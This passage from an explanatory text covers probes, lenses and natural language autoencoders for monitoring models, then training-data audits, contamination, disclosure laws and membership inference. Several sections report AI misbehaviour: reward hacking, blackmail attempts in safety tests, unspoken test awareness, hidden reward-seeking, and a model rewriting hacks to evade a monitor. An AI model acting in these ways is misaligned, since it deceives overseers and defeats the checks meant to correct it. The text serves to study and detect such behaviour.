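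In a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, a probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while an eight-billion-weight model needs roughly eight billion to process the token. A developer can therefore run many probes on everything the model writes with little extra computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the monitoring of its internal traffic, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The probes check every token the model generates and pass on worrying signals, according to *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*.

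A probe needs slower monitors behind it because serious misbehaviour is rare. If 100 runs in a million contain an attempt to cheat, a probe that catches 90% of the attempts and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest runs would produce 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. That is far too many alarms for people to read, but the slower monitors would have to check only about 1% of the runs.

Probes can sometimes detect what a reader of the text misses. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program. The researchers used the difference-in-averages method on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction. They then searched internet text for the passages that activated it most, to check what it represented. One passage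 described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. This is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a quirk of the code examples.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed. Across three open models, it counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. But that count includes behaviours as different as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution. The title also overstates what a probe can show. A signal that accompanies cheating may mean that the model recognised it could cheat, but it doesn't show that this recognition led it to cheat.

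A probe that works on some new data may still fail on other data. The language probes for Gaperon-8B, for example, worked on ordinary French but failed in some layers after the Latin trigger. A cheating probe could fail in the same way if a model represents an unfamiliar kind of cheating differently. Someone also has to think of checking for cheating before they can build the probe, because a probe for one property doesn't detect others.

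### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Lenses don't require labelled examples of the property in question. In mischief (2026), *the logit lens zoo*, a lens is loosely anything that turns activations into something a person can partly interpret, usually a list of likely tokens. The oldest common version, the logit lens, is the method that Geva and colleagues used on the vector for "Iron Man". It applies the network's output matrix $W_U$ directly to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

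$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

where "norm" is the network's usual rescaling. The method assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. If layer 10 represents "Texas" as (1, 0) and later layers convert this to (0, 1), the logit lens will misread layer 10.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for such conversions with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each entry of the final vector would change after a tiny change to each entry of the earlier one. The researchers average it over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

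$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The average includes effects at the current position $t$ and at all later positions $t'$. In the Texas example, $J_\ell$ would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) before the output matrix is applied.

Averaging also removes effects that depend on one prompt. If a direction raises the score of "yes" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, the two effects cancel. A direction that raises the score of "Texas" in most texts remains. A high score for "Texas" therefore means that the activation tends to make the model more likely to write the word at some point, though it may not be about to write it in this answer.

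Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" scored highly in the lens, as did "halfway" and "done" as it counted. The lens output was noise in roughly the first third of the network and mostly the next token in the last few layers.

In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "panic" appeared in the lens even when the model didn't write them, and "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when the scenario was artificial. Removing the representations behind "fake" and "fictional" could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. This suggests that these representations affected its behaviour, though removing them can also create an unnatural internal state.

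A training experiment gives further evidence that the model uses the representations the lens detects. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement.

They interpret their results through global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised processes share a small amount of information through a common hub. When they suppressed the directions found by the lens, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare only function and take no position on whether the model has experiences. The comparison is useful for monitoring because it suggests that the lens covers an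 important but small part of the computation.

Most of the model's features lie outside the part of an activation that the lens covers. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions together might reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few directions with positive weights, and they describe the limit on the number of directions as somewhat arbitrary. A percentage for how much of an activation the lens covers would depend on that limit. The basic lens also has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

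In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions contribute very noisy slopes, which make a plain average unreliable. The new method groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It also computes the slopes differently and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. In the researchers' tests, it identified intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It still uses one matrix per layer, so running it takes no more compute.

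### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can be hard to interpret. "Reward" and "bias" might come from a model exploiting its training, or from a text about psychology. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained language models to describe an activation in several short paragraphs instead. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

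1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one of the tokens in a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$.
2. The reconstructor receives only $z$ and produces a vector $R(z)$, its estimate of $h$.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

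A description that leaves out something important should make the activation harder to rebuild. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

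The reward does not depend on whether the description is true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

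To check whether the descriptions hid information in a code, researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting known facts about the input or the model's behaviour, although some gains were small. In one test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

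### Do the descriptions match what the model uses?

One way to find out is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet in which the model plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", this time in Opus 4.6. In the description of the activation at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta$, to steer the model:

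$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the push may simply have made that word more likely.

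Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward, but the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than it did after random steering. The edit didn't name any number, so it seems to have changed something that the choice depended on. However, the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

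### Measuring awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. In a test described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning in that run didn't mention a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

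Because no one can check such a description against the model's actual belief, the researchers tested whether their measure rose and fell when it should. They had the verbaliser describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and counted a response as showing awareness if another model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. The second model's judgements matched human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions.

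The measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions from inside Anthropic, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing tests. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting test questions to sound more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on 11 evaluations, though some differences were small enough to be chance.

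Together these results make it likely that the descriptions reflect unspoken awareness of being tested. The percentages are hard to interpret, partly because one positive description among 50 is enough to flag a response. If each description had a 0.1% chance of being a false positive, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake. Comparing two tests is therefore more informative than looking at either percentage alone.

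The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed in writing. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

### Invented details and missed content

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage on Korean royal history, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The general topic was usually right, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The rate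 of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

These checks all test claims about the text, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model intends are harder to check, and the verbaliser is a full language model that might infer a plausible intention rather than find it in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest explanations and test these with other methods, as they did with the Russian replies.

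An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model suspects it is being tested. This is convenient for someone who already knows what to ask, but the question itself suggests an answer, so invented answers can be harder to spot. In experiments, rewording a question changed an oracle's score by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response about electronic locks, invented an explanation involving memorable brand names.

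Natural language autoencoders also take too much compute to run on every token. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. An investigator therefore has to choose which passages to describe, perhaps with the help of a probe. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries.

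The descriptions also depend on which layer is read. In a model trained to exploit known biases in its reward system, an autoencoder just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned those biases as a general phenomenon. Descriptions from another autoencoder, two-thirds of the way up, named particular biases but not the general idea. Some information may not appear in words at any layer. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe it even when another method can detect it in the activations.

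## What is in a training set, and who is able to check?

Finding the text that a model learned something from requires looking at the training data, which only the developer can do for most commercial models.

### What there is to inspect

OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is a useful example because its maker, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes all of its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Almost all of this is pretraining text, with only 1.6 billion tokens from post-training. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about nine years for the post-training data and about 26,000 years for the rest.

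Most pretraining text starts as web pages, which developers then filter heavily. C4, a public corpus, comes from a single copy of the web made in April 2019. Filtering reduced its English text from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion, so an auditor who sees only the final version can't tell what the filters removed. Developers also add synthetic data, which other models generated, and human feedback, such as people's choices between two answers.

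Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because much of the text doesn't exist until training begins. The developer supplies environments, each with a task and a program or model that scores attempts, and the model being trained writes the attempts. An auditor therefore has to check the scoring as well as the text.

### Counting and searching

Since nobody can read a whole corpus, auditors count things in it and search it for particular strings. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues did this for C4, which Google researchers had released with little description of its contents. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations, some made from imperfect scans. C4 also contained about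 34 million tokens from US military websites.

One of C4's filters deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. It disproportionately removed writing in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. Without that filter, C4 would have had 198 billion tokens instead of 156 billion.

Two years later, in *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. To find duplicates, they computed a hash for each document, which is a short code that is always the same for identical text. Comparing hashes takes far less memory than comparing documents. About half of the documents in RedPajama, a corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model, had an exact copy elsewhere in the corpus.

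Comparing hashes misses copies that differ by even a single character, but document lengths can expose some of them. C4 had no exact duplicates, yet certain lengths were suspiciously common. Some of the documents of those lengths came from a reverse phone lookup site that had used the same template to generate a page for each phone number.

Elazar and colleagues also searched for personal data using patterns, such as the usual format of a phone number. They estimated that one web corpus, mC4-en, contained about 200 million email addresses and four billion phone numbers. Patterns can match the wrong text, so they checked 100 matches of each type by hand. In a set of image captions, only 7% of the phone number matches were real.

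### Illegal images and missing licences

Hashes also helped uncover child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the images with hashes of known abuse material, including perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. Because hash lists contain only material that someone has already identified, Thiel also used classifiers and looked for images similar to the known ones. This produced new candidates for outside experts to verify.

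The search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it down. It later put the dataset back online with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it.

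A licence audit checks where a dataset came from and what its creators allow others to do with it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets with the help of legal experts. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. On Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, 66% of the analysed licences were in a different category of permitted use from the one the original author had chosen, often a more permissive one. People had repackaged the datasets many times and lost the licence terms in the process. Even a correct licence may not give users the permission they need, because someone who compiles a dataset from other people's writing may not own the rights to that writing.

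### Letting models read the data

Auditors increasingly use models to identify what a document is about or whether its tone is hostile, because counting can't reveal either. Mahari and colleagues had GPT-4 label the topics of 100 examples from each dataset. Elazar and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier over their corpora and found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. A simple classifier can label every document, but a large language model is usually too expensive to run on more than a sample.

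Sampling works well for common kinds of text and badly for rare ones. If a fraction $p$ of the documents is harmful and an auditor draws $n$ at random, the chance of drawing no harmful ones is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Dolma 3, the corpus behind Ai2's newer Olmo 3 models, has about 1.26 billion documents, and a research team at Georgia Tech sampled 5.68 million of them for a study. If one document in ten million were harmful, or 126 in all, a random sample of 5.68 million would contain none of them 57% of the time. Missing them could matter, because a small number of documents is sometimes enough to affect a model.

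### Exact search over trillions of tokens

Someone who knows which words to look for can search the whole corpus, provided that it has an index. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built one for five trillion tokens using a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For a corpus that consists only of "the cat saw the dog", the list is:

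| Row | Text from this position onwards | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat saw the dog | 2 |
| 2 | dog | 5 |
| 3 | saw the dog | 3 |
| 4 | the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| 5 | the dog | 4 |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To count "the", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it, rows 4 and 5, and gets two. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a row among five trillion takes about 42 comparisons.

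The index stores only the positions and the original text, which together take seven bytes per token. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 10 terabytes, and one large computer built that index in two days. Counting how often a phrase of any length occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

### From an answer to matching documents

OLMoTrace uses this index to link a model's answer to its training text while the user waits. It works in five steps:

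1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. Matches can't run across sentences or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive matches. The program multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the matches with the lowest products, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
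3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and the answer, giving more weight to rare words.

The first step needs only one lookup per starting position because the list is sorted, even though an answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible stretches. Suppose the answer contains "the cat ran". In the small corpus above, this phrase would belong between rows 3 and 4. The longest match starting from its first word must be in one of those two rows, and here it is "the cat", from row 4. The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

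In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. A user can open the pages and judge whether they are reliable. In a second example, the model solved a competition problem, and a step in its calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data.

### Why a match is not a cause

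Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The competition problem, for instance, involves choosing four things from ten, a standard calculation that a model could have learned from thousands of other examples. If removing the matching document would leave the answer unchanged, the document isn't a cause under the removal test.

Short matches are also common in text that nobody copied. In their work on infini-gram, Liu and colleagues compared human writing with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. For the median token, the sequence of six tokens before it still appeared in the corpus. These matches don't show that the writers learned the phrases from those documents.

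Matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share, so the true source often no longer ranked first for passages longer than 15 tokens. Nor can matching find text that influenced a model without resembling its output, such as the database rows and LaTeX that Chen, Luo and Pan linked to induction heads.

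The part of an answer that most needs explaining may be too short to match usefully to training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B in several languages. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision, partly because a decision takes few words. Searching the training data for "yes" would return an enormous number of documents without explaining why the model gave that answer.

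Statistics about a whole corpus can't show on their own that the data caused a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions that required it to choose between members of different ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The corpus is a plausible source of the bias, but showing that it is the source would require changing the data and retraining the model, or estimating the result with an attribution method.

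### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark contamination means that a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training, so it can score well from memory. Anyone with access to the training corpus can search it for the test. Elazar and colleagues looked for 82 test sets in four corpora and counted a question as present if all its parts appeared in the same document. They found no questions from 67 of the test sets, but all of COPA, a test of cause and effect, was in the RedPajama corpus.

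A match can be harmless if it contains only part of a test item. In one test that Dodge and colleagues checked, a model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. More than half of the sentences were in C4, but fewer than 2% of the questions were. They found more serious contamination in a test of summarising news articles, where C4 contained 15% of the correct summaries. Exact search also misses translated or reworded questions, so finding no match doesn't rule out contamination.

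Someone without access to the corpus can only question the model. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had widely used to compare models. Each task comes from a real bug report in a public software project, so the correct fix is public as well. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns per task to draw out what the other model had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the answer.

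All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change and line numbers for one fix. OpenAI's examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so readers can't work out how much of the top score of 80.9% came from memory.

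Faulty tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct solutions unless they used a function name that the task never mentioned. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test when a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

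OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Benchmark makers can help developers avoid contamination by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every file. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it. This works only if developers run the filter and people who copy the questions elsewhere keep the string.

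### Who can look

Outsiders can run all of these checks on a fully open model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty traced Olmo 3's social reasoning to kinds of training text. They needed the corpus, the model and the tests, and they had to know that the model had trained on the documents they were studying. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so researchers can study their activations but can't search for the source of a behaviour.

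For closed models, the public depends on what developers report about themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company checked the post-training data for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Before training, Anthropic looked for environments that the model could exploit or whose instructions conflicted with their scoring. It fixed many problems but missed others, and has not measured what share it catches. During training, monitors examined the model's attempts. Anthropic used the same tools to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning.

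Anthropic tested a key part of the monitoring on known examples of reward hacking. It caught about 90% of the hacks often enough for each to count as a severe problem. The hacks it missed included a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. When Mythos could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

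Anthropic also disclosed a technical error that searching the training text would not have exposed. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, the scoring code could see the model's written reasoning, which may have affected how openly the model reasons. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some faults leave no visible sign in the post-training data. Anthropic believes that the blackmail its models have sometimes attempted in tests came from pretraining. It also warns that examples that look harmless individually can together teach a bad habit.

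### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must describe the main sources of data and, for text collected from the web, name the domains that supplied the most. It doesn't have to list individual works.

These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

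California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that the state's residents can use. According to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve listed topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on a particular drawing may learn the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

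xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend it, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) covers the ruling). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Its ruling may also affect other AI transparency laws, according to the legal publication Lawfare, because it could determine how strictly courts review them under the right to free speech.

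### The case for secrecy and the replies

xAI argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in the words of the lawsuit quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also says that developers spend a great deal of time and money finding good data, which competitors would get for free.

Developers also have other reasons to withhold their training data. Mahari and colleagues point to the work of tracing thousands of sources and the fear of copyright suits. Anthropic removed parts of its risk report that it thought could help people misuse its models or reveal commercially sensitive information, though it let employees and some outside reviewers see those parts. Publishing a full corpus can also spread the personal data or illegal material in it, as the LAION-5B case showed.

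CAIDP, a group that supports the law, objects on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. The page also says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems it increasingly relies on.

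The trade secret argument is more convincing for filtering methods and the exact proportions of a data mixture than for a general list of sources, which is roughly what both laws require. But such a list is of little use for tracing. It wouldn't have revealed the phone directory pages in C4 or the abuse images in LAION-5B, which researchers found only because they could search the data itself. A developer could allow such searches without publishing its corpus, for example by letting approved auditors query an index that returns counts and short excerpts. Neither law requires this, so an author who suspects that a closed model was trained on a particular book still has to look for evidence in the model's behaviour.

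## Can an outsider tell whether a text was used in training?

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so an outsider can check whether a model predicts a particular text suspiciously well. Researchers call this membership inference and call a text from the training set a member. Most of these tests need the probability of every token, which only some commercial services provide.

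### Comparing the model with a reference

The simplest test computes the model's average loss per token and calls the text a member if the loss is below a threshold. But any competent model gives a form letter a low loss, even one it has never seen. Better tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the text:

$$s(x) = \bar{L}_{\text{reference}}(x) - \bar{L}_{\text{target}}(x)$$

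With a threshold of 0.3, a short story with a loss of 2.6 under the reference model and 2.1 under the target scores 0.5 and counts as a member. A form letter with losses of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.1 and doesn't. Some tests need no reference model and take less compute. Zlib adjusts the loss for how well a file-compression program can shrink the text. Min-K% averages the loss over only the least predictable tokens, since a text the model wasn't trained on should contain at least a few tokens it predicts poorly.

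Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA. It trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and asks which group the target's loss $\ell$ fits better:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

In a made-up example, losses average 2.4 for models trained with the text and 2.6 for models trained without it, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.4, the ratio is only about 1.6. The two groups overlap so much that even a loss exactly at the average for models trained with the text is weak evidence that the target was trained on it.

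### Why most accusations would be wrong

Suppose an auditor checks a million texts, and the developer trained on 10,000 (1%) of them. A test that detects 10% of the training texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 1,000 texts correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. If the test still detected 10% of the training texts but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, it would make 990 wrong flags, and about half of its flags would be right.

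Rezaei and Liu pointed out in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) that studies often left out the false alarm rate, although most texts in practice were not used in training. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging a test by how many training texts it detects at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or less. Most of the earlier tests they examined did poorly by this standard.

### Successes that came from the calendar

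Several later tests seemed to work well on language models, but their evaluations were flawed. A popular benchmark called WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. An article about an event in February 2023 can therefore be identified as a non-member from its content alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) trained a classifier on word counts, without using the model. It detected 94.7% of the members at a 5% false alarm rate, far more than the best proposed test did on that benchmark.

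*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between the texts used before and after a developer saved a copy of a model partway through training. The saved copy was trained on the earlier texts but not the later ones, and because developers shuffle their data before training, the two groups differ only by chance. On Pythia, a family of open models, none of six published tests told the groups apart significantly better than guessing at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

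Those tests used little computation. To find out whether more would help, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to run LiRA properly, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They measured the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. When the models were trained on each text once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made detection easier. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

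In one of these experiments, half of the texts in the pool were members, as were 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores. The scores would be less useful if members were rarer. If only 1% of the pool had been members, the same scores would imply that about 2% of the flagged texts were members.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that also covers later stages of training. It uses the open OLMo 2 models and matches members and non-members in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. It also excludes non-members that a search showed to overlap heavily with the training corpus. The best of 18 tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Zlib, one of the simplest, tied for first place, with 0.59 on pretraining data, 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training and 0.67 on post-training data. The 0.78 came mostly from curated mathematics problems, which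 were much easier to detect than other data. Deliberately mismatching members and non-members changed the AUC of some tests by as much as 0.42, so a careless choice of comparison texts can affect the result more than the model does.

### Can anyone know the false alarm rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem for someone who wants to convince a court. A convincing test needs a known false alarm rate, which they define as

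$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \,\sim\, \text{Train}(D \setminus x)}\left[\, T(f, x) \in S \,\right]$$

Here $D \setminus x$ is the training set without the disputed text $x$, $T$ is the test's score, and $S$ is the range of scores that raises an alarm. Measuring the rate of false alarms would require training the model many times without the text. An outsider doesn't have the data and could rarely afford the training.

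Auditors usually estimate the false alarm rate for a text $x$ by running the test on other texts that the developer can't have used, but the rate for those texts can differ from the rate for $x$. Suppose that, because of random variation in training, half of all models trained without $x$ would still give it a very low loss, while every other unseen text gets a high one. For a test that flags texts with low loss, the estimated false alarm rate would be zero, although the true rate for $x$ is 50%.

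Finding better comparison texts only partly helps. An auditor can compare texts from just before and just after the model's stated cutoff date, but the developer may have collected that source a year before the cutoff, and the comparison doesn't help with older texts. An author could also compare a published book with unpublished drafts, as earlier work on dataset inference proposed. Zhang and colleagues object that final versions differ from drafts, and that publication changes other text on the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarise a book doesn't show that the developer trained it on the book itself.

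Given this argument, a low loss can still be evidence that a text was used in training, but a claimed error rate of, say, 1% for one particular book usually rests on assumptions that nobody can check.

### Planting a random string

The false alarm rate becomes easy to calculate if the owner makes a random choice before publishing. An owner can use a canary string, like those in benchmark files, as a trap. Suppose a newspaper picks one of 1,000 meaningless strings at random and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, someone ranks all 1,000 by the loss the model gives them, and accuses the developer if the real string is among the best $k$. Then

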